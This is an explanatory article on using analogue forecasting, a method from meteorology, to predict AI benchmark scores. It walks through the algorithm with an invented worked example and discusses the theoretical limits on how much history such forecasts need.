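# Analogue forecasting of AI benchmark progress: matching a new model's trajectory to earlier ones

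## What analogue forecasting is and what it would predict about AI

Analogue forecasting is a method for predicting how a series of measurements will continue. A forecaster takes the most recent stretch of the series, searches a library of older series for similar stretches, called analogues, and uses what came after them, called their successors, as the forecast. The method comes from meteorology. In principle it could also apply to artificial intelligence, where companies and governments want to know when models will reach a given test score or be able to do something dangerous. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of it on the leading AI scores.

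A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Suppose the best score on a new benchmark has climbed for three quarters, from 8% to 12%, then 20%, then 31%. A forecaster can predict the score three quarters from now without knowing why it rose, by finding older benchmarks whose best scores once made nearly the same climb. Suppose there are four, and three quarters after that climb their best scores were 52%, 58%, 61% and 70%. Their average, about 60%, is the forecast, and their spread gives a rough idea of its uncertainty.

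Matching two benchmarks on score alone can produce a bad analogue, as MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam show. MMLU is a broad test of subjects from history to genetics and law. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the best model scored 43.9% on it in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test from early 2025, the best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% by April 2026. A forecaster who matched that last score to MMLU's 2020 score would expect a score in the mid-80s about three years later. But random guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so 43.9% there is less of an achievement than it looks. The rates of progress also differed. Humanity's Last Exam gained 31 points in little more than a year, while GPT-3's lead over its predecessor GPT-2 on MMLU was under 12 points. A forecaster who compared whole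 stretches of the two trajectories would have rejected this analogue.

The series in both examples is a frontier score, the best score any released model has reached on a benchmark by a given date. It never falls, and it rises in jumps when a developer releases a better model.

Most frontier benchmarks eventually become saturated, as MMLU has. Lee notes that around 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top scores are bunched together well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may raise scores again. This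 difference matters when choosing analogues, because a flat stretch at 40% and one at 92% can be followed by very different trajectories.

Benchmark scores matter to policy through capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or government requires further safeguards or decisions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out the wording that the main companies use for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level, from April 2025, covers a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold, from September 2025, depends on how much additional harm a model would be expected to cause. Neither definition includes a benchmark score, so a forecaster who wants to predict when models will reach a threshold first has to choose a score to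 represent it, and a mistake in that choice will make the predicted date wrong.

### Origin and assumptions

*The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) recounts that until the First World War, weather forecasters relied largely on experience and on their memory of similar maps. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had already argued that the doctrine that the same causes always have the same effects is of little use, because the same circumstances never recur. Scientists can work instead with the looser principle that "from like antecedents follow like consequents". Lewis Fry Richardson, an early advocate of calculating the weather from the equations of physics, used a similar argument against the forecasters' reliance on past maps.

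The meteorologist Edward Lorenz turned the old habit into a defined procedure in 1969, and *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles* (Platzer and Chapron, 2025) credits him with coining the term "analogue". Lorenz favoured Richardson's equations for actual forecasting and used analogues to find out how far ahead the weather could be predicted. His method was to find two very similar states of the atmosphere from different years and measure how quickly the weather that followed them diverged. According to a later thesis, *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, he used five years of data from three levels of the atmosphere to compare more than 400,000 pairs of states, each pair from about the same time of year, and found no truly good analogues.

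The method needs two assumptions, whatever the subject. One is that what follows depends on the present state. In the notation of Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2020), in *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems*, x₀ is the state now, xₜ is the state a time t later, and a fixed rule Φ leads from one to the other:

xₜ = Φᵗ(x₀)

This rule does not depend on the calendar date, so a system in exactly the same state in 2021 and in 2026 would have the same future both times. The other assumption is that Φ is continuous, which means that states close enough together at the start will still be close after time t. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, this helps only for a limited period, because even tiny differences eventually grow large. Platzer, Yiou and their co-authors also require the library to be dense enough to contain something close to the present state,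 and the series in it to follow nearly the same rule as the series being forecast.

An advantage of analogue forecasting, as *Analog Forecasting with Dynamics-Adapted Kernels* (2014) points out, is that it follows the historical record instead of a model's equations, so it avoids errors from faulty equations. This is attractive for AI, where there are no agreed equations for progress.

The assumption about the present state is harder to grant for AI. A benchmark score is one number that results from the state of AI development, and it does not show the computing power, training methods, money and staff behind it. The same paper describes this problem for the ocean, where similar maps of sea-surface temperature can come from quite different underlying conditions, and a forecaster who picks analogues from such maps alone will probably do badly. Platzer and Chapron add that even a perfect match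 on everything observable would likely be followed by a different course of events, because the unobserved details differ. Scores on two benchmarks might both rise from 10% to 30% in nine months, one because developers trained larger models and the other because they wrote training problems that resembled the test. The score histories alone would not distinguish the two cases, and there is no strong reason to expect the next nine months to be the same.

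### Three AI trajectories

A forecaster of AI might try to match a single model's learning curve, the frontier score on a benchmark, or the progress of a group of developers from one generation of models to the next. These are easy to confuse, but each needs a different library of past cases.

A learning curve tracks one model during training. It plots the model's loss (the error that training is meant to reduce), score or reward against training steps or the computing power spent so far. The library would hold the curves of finished runs, and matching an unfinished run to them would give an estimate of where it is heading. That helps an engineer decide whether to let the run continue, but it gives no calendar date for anything after the run ends. Small runs are cheap, so a laboratory can add many to its library. There are few of the largest runs, and the companies that paid for them mostly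 keep the curves private.

The frontier score on a benchmark is tracked over calendar time and pools the work of every developer. To forecast it, the library would hold the score histories of older benchmarks, so its size is limited by how many benchmarks people have kept using. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers issued between January 2022 and November 2025. They required, among other things, text-only tasks, clear scoring rules, up-to-date results for several models and, for benchmarks taken from those reports, appearances in at least five reports. After adding some benchmarks to fill gaps, they had 60, aged 1 to 114 months. The youngest have hardly any history to match, let alone a successor to base a forecast on.

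Other collections are similar in size. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assembled 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers fewer than one in five of the possible model-benchmark pairs. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) starts from a public table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. So a library might contain between a few dozen and perhaps two hundred benchmark histories, many with gaps.

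The number of independent members is even smaller. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* found that two underlying factors account for most of the variation in its table. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on many others, so when a much better model comes out, dozens of frontier scores jump in the same month. Ten analogues that all rose steeply in the same year are therefore closer to one independent analogue than to ten.

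Measuring a developer's progress from one generation of models to the next requires a common scale, since successive generations are rarely tested on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues built one by jointly estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. The same approach underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI. On the paper's version of the scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. A library would hold a sequence like this for each developer, and a forecaster could ask whether a company that is now where OpenAI was in 2023 will take similar steps. There are very few such sequences. The paper's list of notable models includes six from Anthropic, from Claude 2.0 to Claude Opus 4, which give five steps ranging from 0.04 to 0.27 units. With so few cases, one unusual release can change the forecast considerably.

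### How it differs from other forecasting methods

Matching a new model's trajectory against a library of earlier ones is an unusual way to forecast AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, concentrates on expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. Costa (2026) similarly says in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that forecasters often tie their dates to trends in benchmark scores, computing power, release times or expert belief.

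Trend extrapolation is the method most similar to analogue forecasting. The forecaster fits a line or curve to a series' own past and extends it. Ho and colleagues did this with their capability scale. The frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), and a straight line put it at about 4.4 in October 2028. They call the forecast naive because it leaves out whatever is driving the trend.

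An analogue forecaster uses the histories of other series and does not choose a curve's shape in advance. This helps near the top of a single benchmark's scale, where a straight line will carry a score past 100% but a forecast from analogues levels off because the older benchmarks did. The method does worse than a straight line on an open-ended scale like the ECI. The frontier there is always at a level that no earlier model has reached, so there is no earlier case to match, and an average of past levels can never exceed the old record. The forecaster would have to match on growth rates instead, which makes the method close to extrapolation.

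Sarma and colleagues object that trend extrapolation cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. An analogue forecast can predict them, but only if some series in the library began the same way and then rose sharply or levelled off.

Scaling laws are formulas that link a model's loss to what went into training it. The simplest form is L = a·C⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. Each doubling of C then cuts the loss by the same fraction. A scaling law can predict the loss of a training run larger than any before it, which a library of past runs cannot contain. But the formula doesn't include dates. To predict when a model will reach a benchmark score, a forecaster also has to estimate when somebody will use that much computing power (Sarma and colleagues put its growth for leading models at roughly fourfold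 to sixfold a year since 2010) and how loss relates to benchmark scores. The review regards the relationship between such measurements and general intelligence as unclear. An analogue forecast of a frontier score skips these steps and estimates a future date directly from past ones.

People also forecast by ordinary analogy, choosing a past case because its causes seem comparable. Sarma and colleagues, for example, mention the electrification of American factories as a possible precedent for AI. Productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, but Sarma and colleagues add that software spreads much faster.

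*Structured analogies for forecasting* proposes a more disciplined procedure. Experts list analogies, rate how similar each one is to the case at hand and match its outcome to a possible outcome of that case. An administrator then derives the forecast from their answers. On decisions in eight conflicts, 46% of these forecasts were accurate, compared with 32% for experts who didn't use the procedure. Because the test was of people's judgement of conflicts, it provides little evidence about whether matching numerical curves would work.

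In analogue forecasting, a calculation picks the cases, so anyone with the same library and the same measure of closeness will get the same ones. But forecasters must first use judgement to decide which series belong in the library and how to measure closeness. The Glossary of Meteorology defines analogues as two states that are very close "by some measure" and lists several measures in use. Two forecasters with identical benchmark data can choose different measures, find different analogues and predict different dates.

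## How the method works, step by step

The basic algorithm is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. A forecaster describes the present with a vector X, which holds the last m values of the series s up to the current date T:

X = (s(T−m+1), …, s(T−1), s(T))

The forecaster then takes every stretch of m consecutive values in the library that has later values on record, and measures how far each one lies from X. If stretch i comes from the older series rᵢ and ends at time tᵢ, the usual measure is the Euclidean distance:

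dᵢ = √( Σⱼ (s(T−j) − rᵢ(tᵢ−j))² ), with j running from 0 to m−1

The k stretches with the smallest distances become the analogues. Each receives a weight, commonly the inverse of its distance, scaled so that the k weights add up to 1:

wᵢ = (1/dᵢ) / Σₗ (1/dₗ)

The forecast for h periods ahead is the weighted average of the successors h periods after each match:

F(T+h) = Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ(tᵢ+h)

According to Sentiweb's *Prédiction des incidences par la méthode des analogues* (2018), France's flu surveillance network uses the analogue method to forecast the next three weeks of cases. It matches the last five weeks to its historical records and weights the matches by inverse distance.

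### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. The best score on a new benchmark was 10%, 18% and 30% in its first three quarters. The library holds the quarterly best scores on three older benchmarks:

- A: 8, 15, 28, 45, 62, 76, 85, 91
- B: 12, 22, 35, 50, 60, 66, 70, 72
- C: 9, 17, 31, 55, 80, 92

With m = 3 and k = 3, the closest stretches are each benchmark's first three quarters. C differs from the new series by one point in every quarter, so its distance is √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.7.

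| Benchmark | Matching stretch | Distance | Weight | Score one quarter later | Quarters from the match to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 15, 28 | 4.1 | 0.25 | 45% | 5 |
| B | 12, 22, 35 | 6.7 | 0.15 | 50% | Not reached when the record ends, after 5 |
| C | 9, 17, 31 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 55% | 3 |

The forecast for next quarter is 0.25 × 45 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.60 × 55, or about 52%.

### Choosing m, k, the distance and the weights

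If m is 1, the forecaster matches only the current level, as in the poor match between Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU. A longer vector also captures the pace of progress and can make up for some missing information. Rupe, Vesselinov and Crutchfield (2022) explain in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems* that past values of the measured variables stand in for the unmeasured ones. For AI, a longer score history might therefore partly reflect the computing power and effort behind the scores. But close matches become rarer with every value added, and a young benchmark has few values to begin with.

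Short vectors can work well. In *Prediction in Projection*, Garland and Bradley (2015) forecast a laser's fluctuations with a vector of the length that standard theory recommends, and again with only two values. With the full vector, the average error was about 12% of a persistence forecast's error, and with two values it was about 15%. When they adjusted the time between the two values, the error fell to 12%. They recommend the two-value vector only for short-term forecasts.

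Choosing k means balancing noise against relevance. With k = 1, the forecast copies a single history, and *Analog Forecasting with Dynamics-Adapted Kernels* points out that it jumps whenever a small change in the latest data makes a different stretch the closest. In the example, C alone would give 55% and A alone 45%. Using more neighbours averages out noise, but *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) notes that where data are sparse, the neighbours may be quite far away. If k covers the whole library and the weights are equal, the forecast is the average of all the histories.

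In *Learning from the past*, Morel, Morel and Alvarez (2023) forecast COVID-19 cases using a library of 27,418 curves from 61 countries and regions, each 56 days long. They matched the latest 28 days of an epidemic to the first 28 days of every curve. To choose k, the number of neighbours, they treated each stored curve as if it were new, forecast its second half from its first, and looked for the setting with the lowest median error. This gave a k of 121, or 0.4% of the library. The same share of 60 benchmark histories would be less than one history.

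When Morel and colleagues forecast a stored curve, they left out its close neighbours in the database, because overlapping stretches of one epidemic would have made the test too easy. A backtest on AI benchmarks needs a stricter rule, because two benchmarks from the same years share the same model releases. The forecaster should use only scores that were public on the date of the imagined forecast.

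Euclidean distance squares each gap, so one unusual quarter can dominate, and it gives old and recent values equal weight. Morel and colleagues instead added up absolute gaps and gave older ones less weight, so that the first of the 28 days counted about 28% as much as the last. The distance can also include other variables. *Predicting influenza with dynamical methods* (Moniz, Buczak and colleagues, 2016) looked for past weeks that resembled the present in both flu cases and dew point, a measure of temperature and humidity. A forecaster of AI could add the computing power used to train the leading models, but would have to decide how many points of score should count as much as a doubling of computing power.

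The weights often matter less than these other choices. Moniz and colleagues chose seven-week stretches and three neighbours, and found that giving closer matches more weight did not improve the forecasts. Morel and colleagues got slightly better results from a median than from a weighted average. A common alternative to inverse distance is the Gaussian kernel, w ∝ exp(−d²/ε), where a smaller ε concentrates the weight on the best matches. In the invented example, equal weights give a forecast of 50% for next quarter, inverse distance gives 52%, and a Gaussian kernel with ε = 10 gives 53%.

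The concentration of the weights is still worth checking. *Conditional Regime Analog Forecasting with Trajectories* (Vercellino, 2026) reports an effective number of analogues, 1/Σwᵢ², which is lower when the weights are more concentrated. The inverse-distance weights in the example give 2.3, because C has so much of the total weight. This number doesn't correct for benchmarks that jumped together when the same model was released.

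### Lining up the old series with the new one

Before measuring distances, the forecaster has to decide which parts of an older series are eligible to match the present. Calendar dates are useful when similar conditions recur each year, which is why Lorenz compared weather from about the same time of year. AI progress has no known seasonal pattern. Also, if a forecaster matches the current quarter on a new benchmark to the current quarter on an older one, the older benchmark has no later results yet on which to base a forecast.

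Aligning by time since release compares the first year of one benchmark with the first year of another. This makes sense if developers start working on a benchmark when it comes out and improve at a similar rate, but benchmarks differ greatly in how hard they are at release. Suppose scores on a new benchmark were 28%, 45% and 62% in its first three quarters. They would match A's third, fourth and fifth quarters exactly but be about 50 points away from A's first three.

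Aligning by score level would find that match. *Online Subspace Tracking for Damage Propagation Modeling and Predictive Analytics* (2019) describes a version of this for estimating how long a machine will last. An algorithm slides the machine's partial wear curve along each complete curve in the library and measures the mismatch, d, at every position. It then averages the remaining lifetimes with weights of exp(−d²/β), where β controls how quickly the weight falls as the fit gets worse. With benchmarks, one long, slow history can fit at several neighbouring positions and be counted several times. Keeping only the best position from each history avoids this.

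When the aim is to predict the date of an event, alignment by age also requires leaving out past cases where the event happened at an earlier age than the current case has already reached. *Health Prognostics in Multi-sensor Systems Based on Multivariate Functional Data Analysis* (2025) forecasts an engine's lifetime using only past engines that lasted longer than the engine in question already has. Likewise, if a benchmark is two years old and its best score is still below 90%, an older benchmark that reached 90% in eighteen months can't be used to predict when the newer one will.

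Even the boundaries between quarters matter. If a model is released on 1 April instead of 31 March, a whole jump in the frontier score moves into the next quarter, which changes every distance that includes that jump.

### Making a rising series comparable

Averaging past levels fails on any series that keeps setting records. If a series rises from 1 to 8 in steps of 1, the two earlier pairs most like its last two values (7, 8) are (6, 7) and (5, 6). Those pairs were followed by 8 and 7, so the forecast is 7.5, which is below the current value of 8.

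Matching on differences solves this. The forecaster compares changes instead of levels, then adds the average change that followed in the matched benchmarks to the new benchmark's latest value. The new benchmark rose by 8 and then 12 points, A by 7 and 13, B by 10 and 13, and C by 8 and 14. A, which took five quarters to reach 90%, is now the closest match, at a distance of 1.4, and C is second at 2.0. The forecast for next quarter falls from 52% to 49%.

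However, matching on differences ignores the level of the scores. A benchmark whose scores went from 70% to 78% to 90% has also risen by 8 and then 12 points. Adding the 17 points that A's history suggests would bring it to 107%, above the maximum possible score.

The ceiling on benchmark scores also causes a problem for rescaling. Morel and colleagues divided each epidemic curve by its average over the 28 days used for matching, then multiplied the forecast back up, on the assumption that epidemics follow the same course in large and small countries. Dividing benchmark scores this way makes 10, 18 and 30 identical to 30, 54 and 90, even though, with a maximum score of 100, the first series can still triple and the second can grow by at most a ninth.

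For scores bounded by 0 and 100%, a better choice is the logit scale, which replaces a score p, written as a fraction, with

L = log(p / (1 − p))

The logit scale stretches differences between scores near 0% and 100%. A rise from 90% to 95% covers the same distance as one from 50% to about 68%, since both roughly double the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The forecaster measures distances and adds changes on this scale, then converts the result, L, back to a score with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ), which is always below 100%. In the example, the forecast for next quarter is about 50%.

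The logit can also be adjusted for guessing and faulty questions. If random guessing earns a score g and the highest achievable score is c, the forecaster can use log((p − g)/(c − p)). For MMLU, g is 25% and c is about 93%. On a new benchmark nobody knows c yet, and a wrong value matters most near the top of the scale, which affects forecasts of when models will reach 90%. The logit also magnifies noise in low scores. On a test of 100 questions, one lucky answer that raises a score from 1% to 2% changes the logit about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%.

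### From successors to a range of dates

Averaging the successors for each future quarter and finding when the average reaches 90% can give a misleading forecast of when a score will get there. In the example, the average is 84% three quarters from now. C's record ends there, so the fourth-quarter average includes only A and B and drops to 79%, even though a frontier score can't fall. After five quarters the average is only 84%, although two of the three benchmarks have passed 90% by then.

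Reading a date off each analogue works better. C reached 90% three quarters after the match and A after five, for a weighted average of 3.6 quarters. That average leaves out B, the slowest of the three, so it makes the date look too early.

Statisticians have the same problem when they study how long patients live and some are still alive when the study ends. Chen (2019), in *Nearest Neighbor and Kernel Survival Analysis*, describes a solution that goes back to 1981. It applies a standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, to the nearest neighbours only. With S(t) as the probability that the event has not happened by time t, the formula is

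S(t) = Π (1 − D(t′)/N(t′)), multiplied over every event time t′ up to t

Here D(t′) is the total weight of the analogues that reached 90% at time t′. N(t′) is the total weight of those that had not reached it before then and whose records still ran. In the example:

- S(3) = 1 − 0.60/1.00 = 0.40
- S(5) = 0.40 × (1 − 0.25/0.40) = 0.15

The new benchmark therefore has a 60% chance of reaching 90% within three quarters, an 85% chance within five, and a 15% chance of taking longer or never getting there. These probabilities are more useful than "3.6 quarters" to someone who has to prepare safeguards, because they show how likely an early date is and include the chance of a plateau like B's.

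Removing C lowers next quarter's forecast only from 52% to 47%, but it cuts the chance of reaching 90% within three quarters from 60% to zero. There is now a 62% chance of reaching it in five quarters and a 38% chance of taking longer. The early date depended entirely on that one benchmark. A forecaster with a small library should repeat the calculation without each analogue in turn and publish the results.

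In real data, too, curves that match closely can go on to have very different futures. When Morel and colleagues forecast COVID-19 cases in France, Britain and the United States from May 2022, the most similar past curves included some from Romania, Hungary and Italy that then rose sharply in the first omicron wave.

When there are few analogues, a small change in one record can shift the Kaplan–Meier estimate a lot. If B's record had ended one quarter earlier, A would have been the only benchmark left at five quarters, and the estimated chance of a later date would have fallen from 15% to zero. The method also assumes that, among similar cases, when a record ends is unrelated to when the event would have happened, which is doubtful for benchmarks. If developers stop reporting a benchmark because progress on it has stalled, the missing dates are mostly late ones and the forecast will be too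 early. If they stop because it is nearly saturated, the forecast will be too late.

### Local regression and CRAFT

A forecaster can correct for the fact that the analogues don't match the present exactly. Platzer and colleagues compare three ways to read off the successors, and for a single score all three fit one formula:

F = F̄ + b(x − ā)

F̄ is the weighted average of the successors, x is the present score, and ā is the weighted average of the analogues' scores at the time of the match. Setting b to 0 gives the basic method, and setting it to 1 adds the analogues' average change to the present score. Local regression estimates b by fitting a line that relates the analogues' scores at the match to their successors. In the example, F̄ is 51.7, ā is 30.9 and b is about 0.85, so the forecast is 51%.

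In their analysis of chaotic systems, Platzer and colleagues find that regression is the most accurate of the three methods on average, and that adding changes beats averaging levels over short horizons but can produce large errors over longer ones. None of the three can correct for a library whose series follow a different rule from the series being forecast. Regression also needs at least as many analogues as there are values in the vector. The three analogues in the example are too few to fit a line to all three quarters, so the calculation above uses only the latest score.

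CRAFT, the method in Vercellino's paper, changes the weights instead. It was designed for financial series, and it weights a past path partly by the type of future that the path led to. For every past date, the algorithm records the changes leading up to it and the changes that followed. It sorts both sets into a few recurring types, and estimates how often each type of past led to each type of future. In the simplest case, the weight of a past date is then

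w ∝ P(its type of future | the present type of past) × K^ρ

where K is a Gaussian kernel of the distance between the two pasts. With ρ = 0 only the types count, and a larger ρ brings the method closer to ordinary analogue forecasting. CRAFT then draws complete futures from the record at random, with these weights as probabilities.

Suppose that 80% of benchmarks with an opening like the new one kept climbing and 20% levelled off early, as B did. If this factor multiplied the weights in the invented example, B's would fall from 0.15 to about 0.04. That adjustment is sensible if the types are real, but the formula also exaggerates whatever is common. Suppose 80% of all the futures in the library are climbs, and the present doesn't help predict which type will follow. Climbs are then favoured twice, because there are more of them and each has a higher weight. If all the pasts are equally close,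 CRAFT will draw a climb 94% of the time (0.8² divided by 0.8² + 0.2²). The formula therefore understates the chance of rare plateaus or sudden jumps, which is a problem for anyone worried about them.

Vercellino tested CRAFT on simulated prices for three assets that switched between three recurring patterns, the kind of data it was built for. Over 18 forecast dates, its average error, measured across the whole range of predicted outcomes, was 0.0238, compared with 0.0233 for ordinary analogue forecasting and 0.0229 for drawing past futures at random. The difference between CRAFT and ordinary analogues was not statistically significant, though CRAFT reproduced the correlations between the assets better. Eighteen dates are too few for a firm conclusion, but the test gives no reason to prefer CRAFT for predicting a single benchmark score.

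CRAFT also has many settings, including the length of the profile, the number of types and the value of ρ. The *CRAFT 0.4.0* release notes describe an automatic search that tries different settings and ranks them by backtest performance. With only a few dozen benchmark histories to test on, such a search could easily pick settings that did well by luck.

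## What theory says about how much history is needed

The theory behind analogue forecasting concerns recurrence, a system's return to a state close to an earlier one. It gives a rough estimate of how large a library must be for a forecaster to expect a good match. The required size depends mainly on how many independent quantities describe the system, and a few dozen benchmarks are probably too few.

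### Recurrence and the wait for it

In 1890 the mathematician Henri Poincaré proved that certain systems keep returning close to where they started. The theorem concerns a system's phase space, the set of all its possible states, with one dimension for each variable. The phase space must be bounded, and the system must change according to a fixed rule that preserves volume. This means that a cloud of nearby starting states may stretch and fold, but its volume stays the same. Almost every state in such a cloud will then return to the cloud's original position infinitely many times. The cloud can't keep moving into new regions, because infinitely many separate copies of the same volume would not fit in a bounded space. Two of its positions must therefore overlap, and running the rule backwards from the overlap shows that some states return to where the cloud began.

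Most real systems lose energy, so the cloud does shrink, and the system settles into a smaller set of states called an attractor. Cecconi and colleagues explain that the theorem still holds for these systems if they are ergodic, meaning that a typical trajectory spends a fixed share of its time in each part of the attractor over the long run. The starting state must also already be on the attractor.

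The theorem guarantees that analogues exist, but as *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction* (2018) points out, it gives no information about the time between one return and the next. That comes from Kac's lemma, a 1947 result by the mathematician Mark Kac. If μ is the share of time that an ergodic system spends in a small region, the average wait between visits is

⟨τ⟩ = 1/μ

A system that spends 1% of its time in a region will be there about 100 times in 10,000 steps, so the visits must be about 100 steps apart on average.

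### From the wait to the size of the library

Suppose a forecaster wants a match within a fraction ε of the range of each variable. If a single quantity describes the system, the acceptable values take up about ε of the range. With two independent quantities they take up about ε² of a square, and with D quantities about ε to the power D. By Kac's lemma, the number of records needed is then roughly

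M = (1/ε)ᴰ

D is the effective dimension, the number of quantities that vary independently. It can be much smaller than the number of variables, and it doesn't have to be a whole number.

| Match required | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 3 | D = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20% of the range | 5 | 25 | 125 | About 16,000 |
| Within 10% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Within 5% | 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 64 million |

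Akhtar and colleagues collected 60 benchmark histories, which is enough for a 10% match in only 1.8 dimensions (log 60 divided by log 10).

Even that estimate is optimistic, because the rule describes an average. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, show that with M histories in D dimensions, the chance that the best match lies within ε is 1 − exp(−Mεᴰ). With 60 histories, the chance of a match within 10% is almost 100% in one dimension, 45% in two and 6% in three. A forecaster who wants a 95% chance needs about three times as many histories as the rule suggests, so 60 histories support only 1.3 dimensions.

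Forecasters need more history if they use several analogues. The typical distance to the k-th best match is about (k/M) to the power 1/D, so a forecaster who wants three matches within 10% is also limited to 1.3 dimensions. In an example from Platzer and colleagues, a library of 10,000 records is large enough to provide one good match in ten dimensions, but 25 good matches in only six.

Cutting each history into overlapping stretches makes the library look larger, but neighbouring stretches are nearly identical. The same paper examines about 40,000 hours of wind data from the sea around Brittany, which amount to only 1,500 to 3,000 independent records because the wind changes little from one hour to the next. If 60 benchmark histories amount to only 20 independent ones because they share model releases, the simple rule again gives 1.3 dimensions.

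The wait for a match also varies a lot around its average, and some states are much harder to match than others. A small library might contain a match for a benchmark whose scores are rising at an ordinary rate, but none for one whose scores are climbing unusually fast. A government would probably most want to forecast the fast-climbing benchmark.

### Why dimension matters more than chaos

Cecconi and colleagues argue that when forecasters have only past data and no equations, the number of dimensions is a more serious obstacle to long-range forecasts than chaos, which people often blame. They tested this on two chaotic versions of a simplified model of the weather around a circle of latitude. With the settings they chose, the version with 21 variables had an effective dimension of about 3.1, and the version with 20 variables had one of about 6.6. Making the match ten times closer makes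 analogues about 1,300 times rarer in the first version and 4 million times rarer in the second. The version with fewer variables doesn't usually have the higher dimension, and they picked these settings to show that the number of variables can be a misleading guide to the effective dimension.

The same problem arises without chaos. If independent pendulums swing regularly at unrelated frequencies, anyone who knows the frequencies can predict their motion perfectly. But the time until they all return to nearly the same positions at once still grows exponentially with the number of pendulums.

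Popovich (2026), in *Contraction versus Recurrence*, measured the wait for a match in a chaotic system with three variables and an effective dimension of about 2.05. As the tolerance for a match tightened from 20% to 10% to 5% of the series' standard deviation, the average wait rose from 222 steps to 607 and then 1,636. Each halving multiplied the wait by about 2.7, whereas the theory predicts a factor of about four. Popovich attributes shortfalls of this kind to the simulation's limited length and how often it is sampled. The theoretical rule is therefore a guide to the order of magnitude, and a real search may need somewhat more or less history than it predicts.

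In 1994 the meteorologist van den Dool calculated that it would take about 10³⁰ years to find two weather patterns over the Northern Hemisphere that match to within the error of the observations, according to a US government climate article, *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014). That figure, which far exceeds the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years, explains why Lorenz found no truly good analogues in five years of data. The simple rule gives a number that large for a 10% match on thirty independent quantities.

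*Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017) puts the practical limit of analogue forecasting at about five or six dimensions. That limit applies to subjects with long, dense records, such as laboratory measurements, and AI benchmarks have no comparable records.

### Three sources of error

A forecaster who does find a reasonable match can still be wrong. In their 2020 study of chaotic systems, Platzer and colleagues show that the gap between an analogue's successor, aₜ, and the real outcome, xₜ, is approximately

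aₜ − xₜ ≈ R + J·(a₀ − x₀)

Here a₀ − x₀ is the initial mismatch between the analogue and the present. J measures how much the system stretches or shrinks that mismatch over time t. R is the error caused by the analogue following a different rule from the system being forecast.

A larger library reduces the mismatch but does nothing about the stretching. In a chaotic system a small gap grows roughly as e^(λt), where λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long the gap takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast remains useful for about

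T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε)

Making the match ten times closer extends the forecast horizon by only 2.3 Lyapunov times, and in three dimensions it requires a library 1,000 times as large. Nobody seems to have estimated a Lyapunov time for AI progress, and it isn't clear that the concept applies, since hidden causes could make two similar benchmarks diverge even without chaos.

A larger library doesn't reduce R either. Platzer and colleagues simulated a system in which one parameter was 10, and drew analogues from a version where it was 9. The error from the initial mismatch was much larger for the 100th-best match than for the 10th-best, but the error from the different rule was the same for both. In AI, the rule might change if developers discovered a better training method or began to train for a skill they had ignored. Even a perfect match from before the change could then give a bad forecast,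 however many such matches the library held.

### A score that never goes back

Poincaré's theorem does not justify analogue forecasts of a frontier score. The theorem requires a bounded phase space, and an open-ended scale such as the ECI has no upper bound. A score between 0 and 100% is bounded, but a frontier score that has passed 40% will never be at 40% again. The theorem covers only states on the attractor, which here is the final plateau, so it does not cover the climb. Kac's lemma leads to the same conclusion, because the long-run share of time that the score spends at 40% is zero, which makes the average wait for a return infinite. Only saturation recurs, and a persistence forecast works just as well there.

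The dimension rule is still useful for a library of many separate series, where no series has to return to its own past as long as one of the others once passed nearby. Such a library needs roughly (1/ε)ᴰ histories to cover the possibilities. Platzer and Chapron include independent simulations of the same system among the possible sources of analogues. Those simulations obey the same equations because somebody programmed them that way, but a forecaster has to assume that a benchmark from 2026 will behave like one from 2021.

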